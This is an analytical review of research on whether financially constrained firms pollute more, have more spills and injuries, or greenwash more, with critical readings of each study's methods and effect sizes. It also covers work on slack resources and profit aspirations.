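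The two findings may be compatible, because Xu and Kim measured the quantity of chemicals released, while Goetz looked at whether a plant adopted a new way to reduce emissions. Some of the plants he studied were also under scrutiny for an earlier violation, so their owners had evidently done too little to prevent violations before. In both studies, firms spent their limited money where they expected a penalty.

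### Carbon emissions around the world

Carbon dioxide does its harm slowly and everywhere, and many countries barely restrict it, unlike toxic chemicals, which threaten people who live near a factory and which US law regulates heavily. Ng, Wang and Yu (2023), in *Corporate Decarbonization under Financial Constraints*, studied carbon emissions at firms in 51 countries from 2005 to 2018. Financially constrained firms emitted more, both in total and relative to their size, and were less likely to adopt measures to cut emissions.

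Ng and colleagues used three kinds of event to test whether financial constraints cause higher emissions: the rise in the cost of debt during the 2008 financial crisis, jumps in the price of oil, and downgrades of a government's credit rating, which can make borrowing more expensive for firms in that country. All three tests supported a causal link. Downgrades and crises also reduce demand, and a firm that sells less will usually emit less in total. That should make higher emissions at constrained firms harder to find, so lower demand doesn't explain the result.

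Strict environmental law weakened the link between financial constraint and emissions, but government support for green investment did not. Ng and colleagues had predicted this difference, arguing that a firm desperate for cash will put projects that pay off soon ahead of climate projects, even if the government offers to share the cost. A fine is harder to ignore because it directly reduces the firm's cash.

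*Government Environmental Financial Assistance and Corporate Environmental Performance* also reports disappointing results for subsidies. Larger subsidies were not linked to fewer later EPA violations or severe environmental incidents, while larger green loans from the government were. Loans may work better because lenders have a reason to check how firms use the money. However, the results for individual chemicals were contrary to the policy's aims, so the benefit of loans depends on which outcome is measured.

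Ng and colleagues found that financially constrained multinationals responded to strict rules at home by moving polluting work to subsidiaries in countries with weaker rules. They did not spend more on the environment or develop more green technology. Their higher emissions then made it harder to raise money from international investors, which could leave them even more constrained.

### Oil and chemical spills

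A firm pays for much of the damage when it spills something, so preventing spills can be good business even for a firm that doesn't care about the environment. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, show why a constrained firm may still cut back. In their model, a firm spends M on prevention, which lowers the probability of a spill, P(M). A spill costs the firm S. If the firm has to raise an amount E from outside, it also bears an extra cost C(E), such as fees. The firm does best to spend on prevention until

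−P′(M) × S = 1 + C′(E)

The left side is what the last dollar of prevention saves in expected spill costs. The right side is that dollar plus the extra cost of raising it. If the next dollar of prevention would save $1.20, a firm with spare cash spends it, but a firm that would have to pay an extra 40 cents to raise it does not, because the dollar would cost it $1.40. So a shortage of money can stop even prevention that would pay for itself. S also covers only the firm's own costs, so the firm ignores harm to neighbours that it never has to pay for.

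Cohn and Deryugina tested this using spills reported to the US Coast Guard's National Response Center from 1990 to 2012, which they matched to listed companies. The average firm had 0.11 spills a year, and about 5% of firms had any spill in a given year. When a firm's cash flow was one standard deviation higher, it had about 2% fewer spills that year and about 3% fewer the next. This relationship is very weak, because one standard deviation of cash flow in this sample equals 62% of a firm's assets.

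The timing fits the explanation, though. Spills from equipment failure were linked mainly to cash flow in the previous year, while those from operator error were linked mainly to cash flow in the same year. Neglected equipment takes time to fail, but overworked or badly trained staff make mistakes quickly. Spills also rose when a firm's sales grew faster, as they would if firms were spending money on expansion that could have gone to prevention.

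Cohn and Deryugina then used two outside events, starting with the 2004 tax holiday. They compared 886 firms that had foreign profits with 886 similar firms that had none. In 2006 and 2007, the firms with foreign profits had 0.030 fewer spills a year than expected from the comparison.

The second was the credit crisis that began in August 2007, when lenders became reluctant to renew loans. Firms whose debts happened to fall due then had to find cash or pay high interest, unlike firms whose debts fell due years later. Few firms could have foreseen the crisis when they chose their repayment dates. In 2009 and 2010, the firms with a lot of debt falling due had 0.025 to 0.036 more spills a year than similar firms.

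Cohn and Deryugina compare these changes with the average of 0.11 spills and conclude that spills changed by 23% to 33%. This overstates the effect of the tax holiday. The firms with foreign profits averaged 0.254 spills a year before the act, so a drop of 0.030 is closer to 12%. When Cohn and Deryugina compared firms only within the same industry, the tax holiday result also lost its statistical significance in the main test, while the crisis result generally held up.

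### Workplace injuries

Of the outcomes researchers have measured, workplace injuries are the closest parallel to the accidents that AI developers spend money to prevent. In both cases, firms struggle to show investors the accidents they have prevented. The parallel is loose, because workplace injuries are common enough to count every year and mostly hurt the firm's own staff.

Cohn and Wardlaw used injury records that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collected from 25,380 workplaces between 2002 and 2009. About 4 employees in 100 were injured each year. When a parent company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%. Cohn and Wardlaw note that this effect is larger than the one earlier research found for safety inspections that end in a fine.

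The study compared each workplace with itself over time, so the link between debt and injuries is not simply due to dangerous industries borrowing more. Debt in later years had no link with injuries, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt. But cash flow and cash holdings had no clear link with injuries in the same comparison.

Cohn and Wardlaw therefore used three outside events, including the tax holiday and the credit crisis. The third was the movement of oil prices between 2002 and 2009. When oil becomes more expensive, an oil producer has more cash, and it can spend some of this at workplaces that have nothing to do with oil. Cohn and Wardlaw looked only at those other workplaces. They converted each result into the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, which here is about 15% of assets:

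| Event | Effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | 8.7% fewer with more cash | The size of the windfall is an estimate |
| Credit crisis, 2007–2008 | 11.9% more with less cash | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Oil prices, 2002–2009 | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 150 affected workplaces, from 19 firms |

The evidence from the tax holiday is the most convincing of the three, because injuries at the two groups of workplaces followed almost the same path before 2004.

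An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found instead that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that it did not follow the same workplaces over time. It also measured safety by the violations inspectors found, but a firm short of money may cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule. Xu and Kim similarly found that firms cut pollution control in the places regulators watched least.

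Cutting safety may not save money in the long run. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's injury rate goes with a 6.1% fall in its market value, and that each injury costs the firm about $99,000. If this is right, firms that cut safety were giving up future profit to save cash now, as one would expect of constrained firms. But badly managed firms tend to have both low values and many injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw do not claim that injuries cause the whole fall.

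Lenders can make safety worse. Loan contracts usually include conditions, called covenants, such as a limit on total debt, and a firm that breaks one gives its lender a say in how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety deteriorates after such a breach because lenders press the firm to cut costs. So a lender that watches a firm closely might make it more careful about its claims but also less safe.

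### Firms close to bankruptcy

A firm in financial distress has a further reason to neglect pollution, because it may never have to pay for the clean-up. Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code lets a company cancel some of its debts and keep operating. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the Supreme Court treated a duty to clean up a polluted site as a claim for money, which bankruptcy can cancel like other debts. The cost then falls on taxpayers, and more of the firm's assets are left for its lenders, so both managers and lenders have little reason to spend money on preventing the damage.

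In 2009, a federal appeals court made it harder for firms to escape clean-up duties through bankruptcy. It held that Apex Oil's duty to clean up a site under the federal hazardous waste law had survived the company's bankruptcy, because that law does not let the government accept money in place of the clean-up. Where such a duty survives, a polluting firm's lenders also stand to lose from the pollution, so they may charge the firm more or insist that it prevent the damage.

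*Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling* tracks pollution at individual wells as their owners approach bankruptcy. The probability of pollution peaks just before a Chapter 11 filing and falls sharply right after. Filing protects a firm from its creditors, so the danger of default drops almost immediately, while slower influences such as the age of the equipment stay the same. Financial distress is therefore a likely cause of the peak. But a firm might also shut down wells when it files, which would reduce pollution for a different reason.

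Constraint and distress are hard to separate in the other studies too. Cohn and Deryugina considered whether the spills in their study happened because firms with little left to lose were gambling. They thought it unclear whether the tax holiday or the timing of debts changed a firm's risk of bankruptcy, since both may have changed only when cash was available. But a firm that can't renew its loans in a credit crisis may well be in distress, so the crisis results probably reflect both constraint and distress.

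### How independent are these results?

Several of these studies rely on the same events:

| Event | Studies that use it |
|---|---|
| 2004 tax holiday | Xu and Kim; Cohn and Deryugina; Cohn and Wardlaw |
| Credit crisis of 2007–2008 | Cohn and Deryugina; Cohn and Wardlaw; Ng and colleagues |
| Changes in oil prices | Cohn and Wardlaw; Ng and colleagues |

The results of all three studies of the tax holiday could reflect some other change at US firms with foreign profits after 2004, rather than an effect of cash. For example, these firms might have been moving their dirtiest and most dangerous work abroad, as Ng and colleagues found that constrained multinationals do. Releases, spills and injuries in the United States would then have fallen without any extra spending on prevention. Cohn and Wardlaw checked for a shift of this kind within the United States and found that firms with foreign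 profits had cut jobs more at their safer workplaces than at their dangerous ones, which is the opposite of what would happen if they were moving dangerous work abroad.

Toxic releases also fell after changes in property prices, after flows into mutual funds and after the Federal Reserve's programme. These events are quite different, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the tax holiday. Together with the injury results, they make it likely that a shortage of money causes some firms to do less to prevent harm. The size of the effect is much less certain. It also varies with the chance of punishment, so an average for US factories may not apply to an industry with few rules.

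None of this shows that constrained firms talk more, because a factory's toxic releases do not depend on what its owner publishes. The ratings that Hong and colleagues and Goetz used are even harder to interpret, because a rating can reflect what a company says as well as what it does. Thomson Reuters, for example, bases its ratings partly on companies' own social responsibility reports, so a firm with new money could have raised its score by reporting more. Goetz could tell that more than reporting had changed only because he also had emissions data.

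## Do firms short of money greenwash more?

Two studies directly tested whether financially constrained firms greenwash more, and both found that they do. A much smaller study found that firms with more debt greenwash less. Other researchers have studied how greenwashing changed when a government made it easier or harder to borrow. Those policies usually also changed how closely anyone checked firms' claims, so it is hard to tell which change affected greenwashing.

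### Large firms in 47 countries

Zhang (2022), in *Are firms motivated to greenwash by financial constraints?*, studied large listed companies in 47 countries and territories. Zhang scored each company's greenwashing by comparing how much it disclosed about environmental, social and governance matters with how well it performed on them, relative to its peers. Financially constrained companies had higher greenwashing scores. Zhang also reports that greenwashing falls where banks and other intermediaries make it easier to raise money, and suggests that high leverage adds to the pressure to greenwash.

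The result held with several measures of constraint, which matters because different measures can pick out almost unrelated groups of firms. But all the companies were large, and large companies usually find it easier to raise money, so the "constrained" ones may be short of money only compared with other large companies.

A bigger problem is that the score compares disclosure with performance, so it rises when a company cuts its spending on pollution control and performs worse, even if its report stays the same. Constrained firms do make such cuts, which could entirely explain Zhang's result without any increase in disclosure.

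### Penalties that companies left out

Official records can avoid this problem. In *Financial constraints and corporate greenwashing strategies in China*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared the official record of environmental penalties against all companies listed in China in 2017 and 2018 with the companies' own disclosures. The companies had disclosed only 13.6% of the penalties. Companies with more debt were more likely to greenwash, and Xia and colleagues conclude that the main motive was a future need for investment and financing.

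This design compares the penalties that authorities imposed on a company with the penalties it reported, so it needs no rating of how green the company is. A company that cuts its pollution control will probably receive more penalties, but this doesn't necessarily change the share it discloses. If it reports one penalty out of five in a good year and two out of ten in a bad year, it has behaved worse but hidden the same share. So if indebted companies hide a larger share, the difference is in their reporting and not only in their conduct.

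The design covers only companies that the authorities caught, and it detects omissions but not exaggerated claims. A company might also leave out a fine because it was too small to interest investors. But Zhang's score has different weaknesses, so a flaw in the ratings is less likely to explain why both studies point the same way.

Debt can't explain most of the failure to disclose penalties, though. Even if heavily indebted companies had received half of all the penalties and disclosed none of them, the other companies would have disclosed only 27.2% of theirs. Most companies seem to have hidden penalties whatever their finances.

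Debt is also an imperfect sign of financial constraint, since a heavily indebted company may hide a penalty because it is close to bankruptcy. The motive that Xia and colleagues report fits better with the argument that firms make green claims to attract funds, because a company that plans to ask for a loan has a good reason to leave a fine out of its report.

### An Indonesian study that found the opposite

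Noor and Sari (2026), in *The Relationship Between Financial Leverage and ESG Disclosure on Greenwashing*, found less greenwashing at companies with more debt, although they had expected more. They studied 32 energy companies listed in Indonesia from 2021 to 2023, and scored greenwashing as an index of green communication minus an index of green practice. The score was 0.283 lower when leverage, measured as total debt divided by total assets, was higher by 1. They think lenders watch indebted companies closely, which makes the companies more careful about their claims.

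The estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from −0.56 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero. Noor and Sari started with 96 observations, covering 32 companies over three years, and had 75 left after removing outliers. Each company can appear up to three times, so the sample holds less information than 75 separate companies would.

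A single company may drive most of the result. Noor and Sari list one whose debts in 2023 were 2.36 times its assets, compared with an average of 0.48. If this observation is among the 75, it accounts for about 60% of the variation in leverage. Its greenwashing score was also well below average. A line from the average company to this one would have a slope of −0.24, close to the −0.283 that Noor and Sari report for the whole sample. A company this indebted is in deep financial distress, and it may have stopped promoting itself for reasons unrelated to scrutiny from lenders.

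The result is also hard to interpret because the regression holds constant how much each company disclosed, which is close to being one half of the greenwashing score. The indebted companies may have talked less or done more. Lenders may well restrain greenwashing in Indonesia, but this study is too small and fragile to outweigh the evidence from the other two.

### China's subsidies for green loans

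If a shortage of money makes firms greenwash, they should do it less when money becomes easier to get. Since 2017, many Chinese cities and provinces have paid some or all of the interest on loans for green projects. *Does fiscal and financial green policy coordination curb corporate “greenwashing”?* (Fang and Liu, 2025) compares listed companies in places that had introduced these subsidies with companies elsewhere, using 12,588 observations from 2011 to 2022. It excludes companies that stock exchanges had marked for special treatment, a label that usually signals financial trouble, so the results are mostly about financial constraint, not distress.

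They use Zhang's method to score greenwashing, which standardises a Bloomberg score for how much a company discloses and a Chinese rating of its performance, then subtracts the second from the first. Before the subsidies, scores in the two groups of places followed similar paths. Afterwards, scores fell by 0.088 where companies could get subsidised loans. This is about 0.08 of a standard deviation, enough to move a company from the middle of the ranking to roughly the 47th percentile.

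The fall was 0.192 among financially constrained companies and 0.059 among the rest, and only the larger fall was statistically significant. This is the pattern one would expect if a shortage of money drives greenwashing, but there are reasons to doubt it:

- Fang and Liu divided companies at each year's median level of constraint, which should give two groups of similar size. Yet they report 2,442 observations of constrained companies and 9,514 of the others.
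- They mark the gap between the two effects as highly significant. By a rough calculation, though, it is only about one and a half times its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance could have moved an estimate. Researchers normally want about two.
- They measured constraint with the Whited-Wu index, so "constrained" may mostly mean small.

Besides supplying money, the policy gave banks more reason to check what companies told them. A third party working for the government has to certify that a project is green, and a bank can face penalties if its loan pays for environmental damage.

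Fang and Liu found signs of both effects. Where subsidies were available, companies became about 3 percentage points more likely to get a green loan in a given year. The chance rose by 6.8 points among companies whose greenwashing scores had been in the lower half in 2016, before the subsidies, but fell by 4.6 points among those in the upper half. The policy thus made funding easier to get for companies that had reported more accurately and harder to get for those that had exaggerated.

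A constrained company might have greenwashed less because it no longer needed to attract money that way, or because exaggeration could now lose it a loan it badly wanted. Another of Fang and Liu's results fits the second explanation, which depends on closer checks. Such checks would uncover the most at companies that disclose little. Greenwashing scores fell by 0.182 among companies that had disclosed none of six basic facts about their environmental management, such as whether they trained staff or had an emergency plan, but by only 0.018 among those that had disclosed at least one.

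A third possibility is that the loans paid for real improvements. The companies' performance would then have risen towards the level of their claims, and their greenwashing scores would have fallen even if their claims had stayed the same. Fang and Liu checked their result with another measure, based only on the companies' reports, and it fell too. However, this measure counts any required item that a company leaves out as greenwashing, so the fall means that reports became fuller or more concrete. If companies had been making green claims mainly to attract funds, one might expect them to say less once the money arrived.

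However, a company whose greenwashing score was one point higher was about 1 percentage point more likely to receive a direct green subsidy, which a government pays without involving a bank. The loan policy did not change this. Companies may have gained from exaggerating when no bank was checking them.

### China's limits on loans to polluters

An earlier Chinese policy seems to have increased greenwashing. In 2012 the country's banking regulator issued the Green Credit Guidelines, which require banks to classify borrowers by environmental risk and to refuse credit to those that don't reduce serious risks. *Corporate Greenwashing Unexpectedly Caused by the Green Credit Policy* (2024) examines listed companies from 2008 to 2023 and treats a company as more exposed to the guidelines if it was in a restricted industry and depended on outside funding. After 2012, the exposed companies got less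 bank credit, and their favourable environmental disclosures grew faster than their environmental investment.

A bank can't cheaply check how clean a factory is, so it relies mainly on the company's own reports. A company that wants to stop being classed as a risk can invest in cleaner production or write a more flattering report, and the report costs much less. The guidelines therefore took money away from polluters but also increased the reward for looking green.

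The effect was weaker at state-owned companies, which banks may treat more leniently, and at companies with a lot of trade credit, such as unpaid supplier bills or advance payments from customers. These companies had less need to impress a bank, which supports the idea that the others greenwashed to get funding.

The measure of greenwashing is odd, though. It counts how many of seven favourable items a company reports, such as an environmental award or an ISO certificate, and divides the count by the logarithm of its environmental investment plus one:

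greenwashing = favourable items reported ÷ ln(environmental investment + 1)

This formula divides by zero if a company invested nothing, because the logarithm of one is zero. The measure is therefore undefined for the clearest cases of talk without action.

The estimated size of the effect isn't believable either. For the most exposed companies, the main estimate implies a rise in greenwashing larger than the whole range of the score. *Corporate Greenwashing Unexpectedly Caused by the Green Credit Policy* also splits the effect into a part that works through bank credit and a part that doesn't. The two parts should roughly add up to the main estimate, but they come to only about a ninth of it, and bank credit accounts for about 17% of that smaller total. The guidelines may still have increased greenwashing, but we can't tell by how much from these estimates.

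Other evidence suggests that banks often failed to tell clean borrowers from dirty ones. Green loans grew to 8.7% of all bank lending in China by 2019 without a matching fall in environmental violations. *Green credit and corporate environmental violations* (Yang, 2025) reports that Chinese firms that benefit from green credit break environmental rules more often. *Can artificial intelligence mitigate greenwashed green credit?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues), a study of 1,209 Chinese loan contracts from 2019 to 2023, describes greenwashing as widespread enough to undermine green credit.

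Greenwashing apparently rose after the 2012 guidelines and fell after the later subsidies, although both linked loans to environmental conduct. One likely reason is that the subsidies required outside certification, which makes false claims harder to get away with. Another is that the guidelines reduced the supply of credit while the subsidies increased it. The studies can't separate these explanations, and they measured greenwashing in different ways.

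### Closer monitoring without new money

Closer government monitoring does not always reduce greenwashing. *Going green or greenwashing* studies China's air quality monitoring network, which brought more scrutiny of firms but no new funding. Using data from 2009 to 2020, it finds that the network increased greenwashing in the short run. Firms with severe financial constraints were more likely to greenwash, as were firms further from a monitoring station. The study attributes these results to monitoring and enforcement that were still limited.

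A city air-quality monitor puts pressure on every nearby factory to look clean, but it may not show which of them caused the pollution. A firm with money can respond by buying filters, while a financially constrained firm may be able to afford only a reassuring report.

Of the policy studies, this one comes closest to showing that constrained firms replace action with talk, because the network did not change how much money they had. But constrained firms differ from others in many ways besides money. They may be younger or less well run, and either could affect how they respond to scrutiny.

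### Financial technology and local business conditions

Financial technology includes digital payments, online financial services and systems for tracking how a company uses its money. It could make funds easier to raise and false claims easier to detect. *FinTech Adoption and Corporate Greenwashing* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,991 listed Chinese companies from 2011 to 2021. When a company's use of financial technology was one standard deviation higher, its greenwashing score was about 3 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100, or 0.2 standard deviations.

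Sun and colleagues argue that financial technology can help companies fund green projects, but they did not test whether easier funding explains the result. They tested two other explanations. Green innovation, measured by how often other patents cite a company's green patents, accounted for about 7% of the link. Managerial efficiency, measured by low overheads relative to sales, accounted for about 9%. More than four fifths of the link remains unexplained.

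A company's fame could explain some of the rest. Sun and colleagues measured a company's use of financial technology by counting news pages that mention it alongside related terms, such as those for payment systems. Large, well-known companies appear in more news and also tend to publish fuller environmental reports. The study controls for sales expenses and years on the stock market, but not total assets.

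Fuller reports matter because of how Sun and colleagues define greenwashing. They check each company's reports for 37 environmental items and combine two percentages:

greenwashing = √(% of items left out × % of reported items without figures)

Suppose a company reports 10 of the 37 items and gives figures for two of them. It has left out 73% of the items and given no figures for 80% of those it reports, so it scores about 76. A company that reports a single item without a figure scores about 99, which ranks it among the worst greenwashers even though it has made almost no green claims.

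This may explain why the Chinese studies disagree about profit and cash. In Sun and colleagues' data, loss-making companies had higher greenwashing scores and companies with more cash flow had lower ones, as one would expect if a shortage of money caused greenwashing. Fang and Liu also studied listed Chinese companies, in mostly the same years, and found higher scores in companies with more debt, but also in those with higher profits or more cash flow. These links were weak, since a difference of one standard deviation in any of the three went with a difference of less than 0.05 standard deviations in the score.

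Companies that are doing well may simply disclose more. That lowers Sun and colleagues' score, which is higher for companies that disclose less. Unless performance also improves, it raises Fang and Liu's score, which starts from how much a company discloses. So whether richer companies appear to greenwash more or less can depend on whether researchers count silence as greenwashing.

The evidence on local business conditions has a similar problem. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Business Environment and Enterprises' Greenwashing Behavior*, analysed 8,104 observations from 2015 to 2022 and found less greenwashing in Chinese provinces with better business conditions. They expected this partly because companies there can raise money more easily, but also because law enforcement is stronger. Their index of business conditions combines 15 indicators, including hospital beds, freight and electricity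 use. Only one, bank lending relative to the size of the economy, measures access to finance.

Company size made more difference to greenwashing scores than business conditions did. Companies in a province with conditions one standard deviation better had scores about 0.05 of a standard deviation lower, while companies one standard deviation larger had scores about 0.23 of a standard deviation higher. Several measures of financial constraint mainly pick out small firms, so on those measures the size result counts against the idea that constrained firms greenwash more. But Chen and colleagues also use a score that subtracts performance from disclosure, and large companies may score higher mainly because they disclose more.

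### Does a shortage of money cause greenwashing?

None of the policies or changes that these researchers studied clearly altered a firm's access to money and nothing else:

| Change | Access to money | Scrutiny of claims | Greenwashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for green loans | Easier for certified projects | Tighter | Fell, apparently more at constrained firms |
| Green Credit Guidelines | Harder for polluting industries | Tighter, but based largely on firms' own reports | Rose |
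| Air quality monitoring | No new funding | Tighter, but with weak enforcement | Rose in the short run, especially at constrained firms |
| More financial technology | Possibly easier, but not tested | Probably tighter | Lower |
| Better business conditions | Probably easier | Probably tighter | Lower |

A better test would use an event like the American tax holiday of 2004. If firms with foreign profits had made more modest or more accurate environmental claims after it, the extra cash would be the likely reason. None of these greenwashing studies uses such an event.

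More money could also narrow the gap between firms' claims and their performance by paying for action. *ESG disclosures, green innovation, and greenwashing* reports that green innovation reduces greenwashing, and more strongly when financial constraints ease. Firms would then greenwash less because they had real action to report, even if they had never used talk as a substitute for it.

Greenwashing may also make firms short of money, which would produce the same correlation that Zhang found. *Greenwashing erodes resilience* (Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, 2026) describes financing constraints as one way greenwashing harms manufacturers. *Green Talk, Costly Walk* (Taddeo, Regoli and colleagues, 2026) found that large US firms with a persistent gap between disclosure and performance pay more for their debt. Reverse causation is a less likely explanation for the results on loan subsidies,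 because one company's reports would rarely affect when its city introduced the subsidies.

The evidence that a shortage of money causes greenwashing is much weaker than the evidence that it causes pollution. Zhang's study and the one by Xia and colleagues agree on the direction of the link, but both report correlations. The policy studies provide better evidence for the narrower claim that firms that need money exaggerate more when a green image is valuable and nobody checks it properly. Even this evidence comes almost entirely from listed companies in China.

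## Do profits and spare money lead to real action?

Spare money leads to real action only up to a point, and profit is a poor predictor of it. When cash or loans became easier to get, firms released fewer toxic chemicals and had fewer spills. But a firm that already has plenty of money may not do more when it gets more. In Hong and colleagues' model, it leaves the extra money unspent. Slack resources theory predicts that successful firms will put more of their spare money into real action.

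If that theory is right, profitable firms should act more, and the gap between their claims and their conduct should be smaller. Greenwashing researchers have mostly studied the gap.

### Profit and greenwashing at 200 European firms

Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki studied the 50 largest listed firms in each of four polluting sectors: energy, materials, industrials and utilities. They scored each firm by the gap between its disclosure grade and its emissions performance. They chose 2023 because the energy crisis had distorted the figures for 2022, and because European rules requiring audited environmental reports had not yet taken effect.

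They started with 36 candidate variables, though several were the same quantity in a different form. The candidates included ROA, return on equity, leverage and the current ratio, which is short-term assets divided by short-term debts and is a common measure of slack. A computer search then built models one variable at a time and kept a variable only if it improved the fit enough to justify a more complicated model. After 421 combinations, Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki settled on a model with four variables, plus controls for sector:

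| Variable | Difference in the gap |
|---|---|
| Firm belongs to a leading national share index, such as the FTSE 100 | +0.78 |
| Firm supports the TCFD, a voluntary framework for climate reporting | +0.86 |
| Renewable share of energy use is one standard deviation higher | −0.31 |
| Environmental share of capital spending is one standard deviation higher | −0.22 |

The gap has a standard deviation of 1.27, so these differences are moderate. The TCFD figure is unreliable because only 19 of the 200 firms did not support the framework.

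None of the financial variables was selected for the model. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki conclude that profitable and struggling firms greenwash to the same degree, and that greenwashing is a strategic choice rather than a symptom of financial distress.

They explain the two negative results with Spence's idea of costly signals, because a firm that has paid for renewable energy or cleaner equipment has less need to exaggerate. But part of the link with renewable energy comes from how the score is calculated, since firms that use more renewable energy usually have lower emissions, which improves the performance half of the score. The data also come from a single year, so firms that already reported accurately may have been more inclined to invest.

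### What it means that the search left profit out

A search like this can easily miss a real but modest effect. By a rough calculation, a variable entered the model only if its estimated effect was at least about 1.5 times its standard error. ROA evidently fell short of that, so the data contain no clear sign of a link, though one may still exist.

Other results limit how strong the link could be. ROA's simple correlation with the gap was between −0.10 and 0.10. When the search could choose only among calculated ratios such as ROA, return on equity and leverage, the best model explained 2.3% of the variation. But in a sample of 200 firms, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.14, so the true correlation could be as strong as the one for environmental capital spending (−0.19).

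The simple correlation between profit and greenwashing was also near zero, so controlling for renewable energy use can't be the main reason the final model shows no clear effect of profit. The control would matter if profits reduce greenwashing by paying for renewable energy, because comparing firms with the same use of renewable energy leaves out that effect.

The sample is a bigger limitation. Few of Europe's largest firms are likely to be struggling, so the study mostly compares firms doing well with firms doing very well. ROA in a single year is also a noisy measure of spare money, especially at energy companies, whose profits depend on oil and gas prices.

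Most importantly, a firm can do a lot to cut its emissions without changing its gap. An average firm in the invented sector from earlier has a gap of zero. If, over a few very profitable years, it halves its emissions from 400 to 200 tonnes per million euros of revenue and improves its disclosure grade from 5 to 7, it scores +1 on both disclosure and performance, so its gap is still zero. If profits generally paid for both better reports and cleaner factories, ROA would have no link with the gap even though slack resources theory was correct.

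The results changed when Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki used LSEG's environmental score instead of CDP's grade. The gaps calculated with the two measures had a correlation of only 0.54. The figure for index membership fell from +0.78 to +0.02. Renewable energy was still associated with a smaller gap (−0.26), but the figure for environmental capital spending weakened to −0.12 and was no longer statistically significant. Adjusted for the number of variables, the model explained 9% of the variation instead of 24%.

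This test kept the same four variables, so it didn't retest ROA. The other results changed so much that the finding on profit might not hold with a different rating either.

### Can a firm have too much slack?

Heubeck and Ahrens (2024) measured slack more directly in *Governing the Responsible Investment of Slack Resources in Environmental, Social, and Governance*. They followed 165 companies from the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the US Nasdaq exchange, between 2010 and 2021. They compared each company's slack with its LSEG environmental, social and governance rating (0 to 100) a year later.

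Their measure of slack combines three ratios:

slack = ½ × [overheads ÷ sales + ½ × (current assets ÷ current liabilities + equity ÷ liabilities)]

Overheads count as slack because a company can cut some of its staff or advertising in an emergency. The other two ratios reflect how easily a company could pay its short-term bills and how much more it could borrow. The average company scored 1.008.

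When a company's slack was one unit higher, its rating was about 1.9 points higher the next year, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Heubeck and Ahrens then allowed the relationship to curve, and estimated that slack S contributes the following number of points to the rating:

5.858 × S − 1.023 × S²

An additional unit of slack therefore adds 5.858 − 2.046 × S points, which becomes zero at S = 2.863. Beyond that threshold, more slack goes with a lower rating:

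| Slack | Points compared with having no slack |
|---|---|
| 1 (about average) | +4.8 |
| 2 | +7.6 |
| 2.863 (the threshold) | +8.4 |
| 4 | +7.1 |
| 5 | +3.7 |

A company with average overheads would reach the threshold if, for example, its current assets were seven times its current liabilities and its equity was four times its total liabilities. The sample averages were 2.3 and 1.3. By a rough calculation, the threshold is two and a half standard deviations above average slack. Few observations therefore lie beyond it, and a handful of companies may account for the decline.

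The exact threshold is also uncertain. Heubeck and Ahrens report a 95% confidence interval of 0.025 to 5.640, which would barely narrow it down. But they report the same interval for several other thresholds, so it may be the range of slack in their data. When they left out the pandemic years, the threshold rose to 3.175.

They found a similar curve for the environmental part of the rating, with a threshold of 2.802, but no link between slack and the governance part. They suggest that moderate slack lets managers take on uncertain projects, while too much makes managers complacent and boards less watchful. Hong and colleagues' model doesn't predict a decline, so if the decline is real, something like complacency would have to explain it.

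LSEG ranks companies against each other, so a company that changes nothing will get a lower rating if others improve. A higher rating may also reflect better disclosure rather than real action. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki used LSEG's environmental score to measure how well a firm discloses, while Heubeck and Ahrens treat the overall LSEG rating as a measure of how well it performs. If the rating partly measures disclosure, companies with moderate slack may simply have spent more on their reports.

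Heubeck and Ahrens also looked at board committees on social responsibility, which were present in about half of the observations. They expected these committees to steer spare money towards good causes. Companies with a committee had ratings about 7 points higher, but an additional unit of slack was associated with only 0.3 more points at these companies, compared with 2.5 more at companies without one.

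This result is consistent with Bowen's argument that rich firms use slack to build departments that protect the core business from change. It could also have a more innocent explanation, such as that committees can advise but don't control the money. The result is also fragile, because having a committee makes no significant difference to the effect of slack in the model that allows that effect to curve.

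### When profits fall short of a target

According to the behavioural theory of the firm, which Richard Cyert and James March set out in 1963, managers judge profit against a target, called an *aspiration*, rather than by its absolute size. They base the target on the firm's own past results or on those of similar firms. An ROA of 6% would please managers whose firm made 2% last year but disappoint those whose firm made 12%. If managers miss the target, they look for something to change.

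Saridakis, Angelidou and Woodside (2023), in *How Historical and Social Aspirations Reshape the Relationship between Corporate Financial Performance*, applied this to 405 US firms from 2010 to 2017. They calculated each firm's target from its own past like this:

this year's target = 0.75 × last year's ROA + 0.25 × last year's target

They also compared each firm's ROA with the average for other firms in its industry. They measured responsible conduct by counting the strengths that KLD's raters credited to each firm, out of a possible 32. Only some of these strengths concern the environment.

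Firms had about 0.27 fewer strengths for every 10 percentage points their ROA was above a target based on their own past, but about 0.27 more for every 10 points above a target based on their rivals.

Suppose a firm made 8% last year, when its target was 4%. Its target this year is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7%. It makes 10%, while its rivals average 6%. Beating its own target by 3 points goes with 0.08 fewer strengths, and beating its rivals by 4 points goes with 0.11 more. The net difference is 0.03 more strengths, which is negligible.

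The two effects cancel almost exactly whenever a firm already ahead on both comparisons becomes more profitable and its rivals don't. A researcher who looked only at ROA could therefore find no link with responsible conduct, even if managers cared a lot about their firm's performance.

Saridakis and colleagues think managers learn different things from the two comparisons. Managers who beat their own record usually know which part of the business was responsible, so they put more money there and less into social programmes. Managers who beat their rivals can't see exactly why, so they keep doing everything they were doing, including the social programmes. The study didn't test this explanation directly.

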